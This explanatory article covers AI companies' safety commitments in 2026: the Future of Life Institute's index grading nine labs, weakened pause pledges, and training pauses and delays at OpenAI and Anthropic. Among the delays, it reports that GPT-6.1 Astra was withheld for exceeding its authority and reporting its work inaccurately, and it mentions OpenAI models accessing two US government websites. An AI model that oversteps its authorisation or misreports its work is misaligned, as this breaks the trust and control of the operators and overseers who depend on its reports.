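In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous limits, and that some had made their commitments depend on what competitors did. Its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

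The institute collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded the companies and decided how much weight to give each indicator, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas.

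| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic still received the best grade for its safety framework a few months after it dropped the pause commitment. A company can therefore weaken its commitments and stay ahead of the others, so its lead is not very reassuring if they are all doing the same. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C over the half-year, but the grade averages so many indicators that readers can't tell how much its weaker pledges contributed to the drop.

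The index has other limits. The institute can't verify most of what companies say about themselves, and a company that publishes little may get a low grade even if its unpublished work is good. The experts' views also affect the grades. The institute itself campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence. Tegmark's criticism of OpenAI's clause and the index's finding about weaker pledges therefore shouldn't count as two independent judgements.

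The finding is still fairly secure, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. The reason for the changes is harder to establish. Competition is an obvious explanation, and some companies' new conditions mention it, but companies also learned that some of their early rules were too vague or too rigid to use. The index can't separate these causes, and its evidence ends before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed.

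### Does commerce always win?

AI companies made several decisions in the second half of 2026 that did not put money first. OpenAI paused some training in August, a few days after Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's pause differs from the race model, in which a team in a close contest wouldn't slow down while its rival carried on.

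OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is another counterexample. The company said in November that its new safety requirements slow down its releases, and cited this model. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a model because of how it behaves, even if it works better than earlier models in ways customers would like. It also shows that people responsible for safety can affect a release, since OpenAI's stated reasons were about authorisation and honest reporting rather than cost or demand.

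But this was a relatively easy case. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its authority and then describes its work badly, so the fault would have hurt sales as well as safety. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and had recently struggled to serve everyone who wanted it. A few days before the announcement, it had disclosed that its models had accessed two US government websites. Another incident would have been unusually embarrassing, so OpenAI would probably have borne a large share of any loss itself.

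OpenAI hasn't published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra needed or the score it got, so outsiders can't tell whether the company held earlier models to the same standard. Public decisions to hold back models are also a biased sample, because a company has good reason to announce a safety delay, but the public may never learn that it released a model despite a tester's doubts. A harder test would be whether a company delays a profitable model whose faults would mainly hurt strangers when a rival is about to launch something similar.

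In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied in January. He considers six weeks substantial when competitors are only a few months apart.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, so investors didn't seem to mind. But it's hard to tell from one day's price why the shares rose, and they had been trading for less than two weeks. The company had also just raised $81 billion, so it could afford a delay better than most. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as a year earlier, it could stop for six weeks and still make about 77% more progress in a year than at its old pace.

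Both companies say that caution puts them at a disadvantage, and they want others to share the burden. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, says that pausing training again in September, after a further incident, put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. It asks for common standards so that careful developers don't lose out. According to Asianet Newsable, critics of Amodei's proposals question whether tighter regulation would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the rules. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by applying the strictest rules only to developers of the most capable models, and by letting people with no stake in those companies set the limits.
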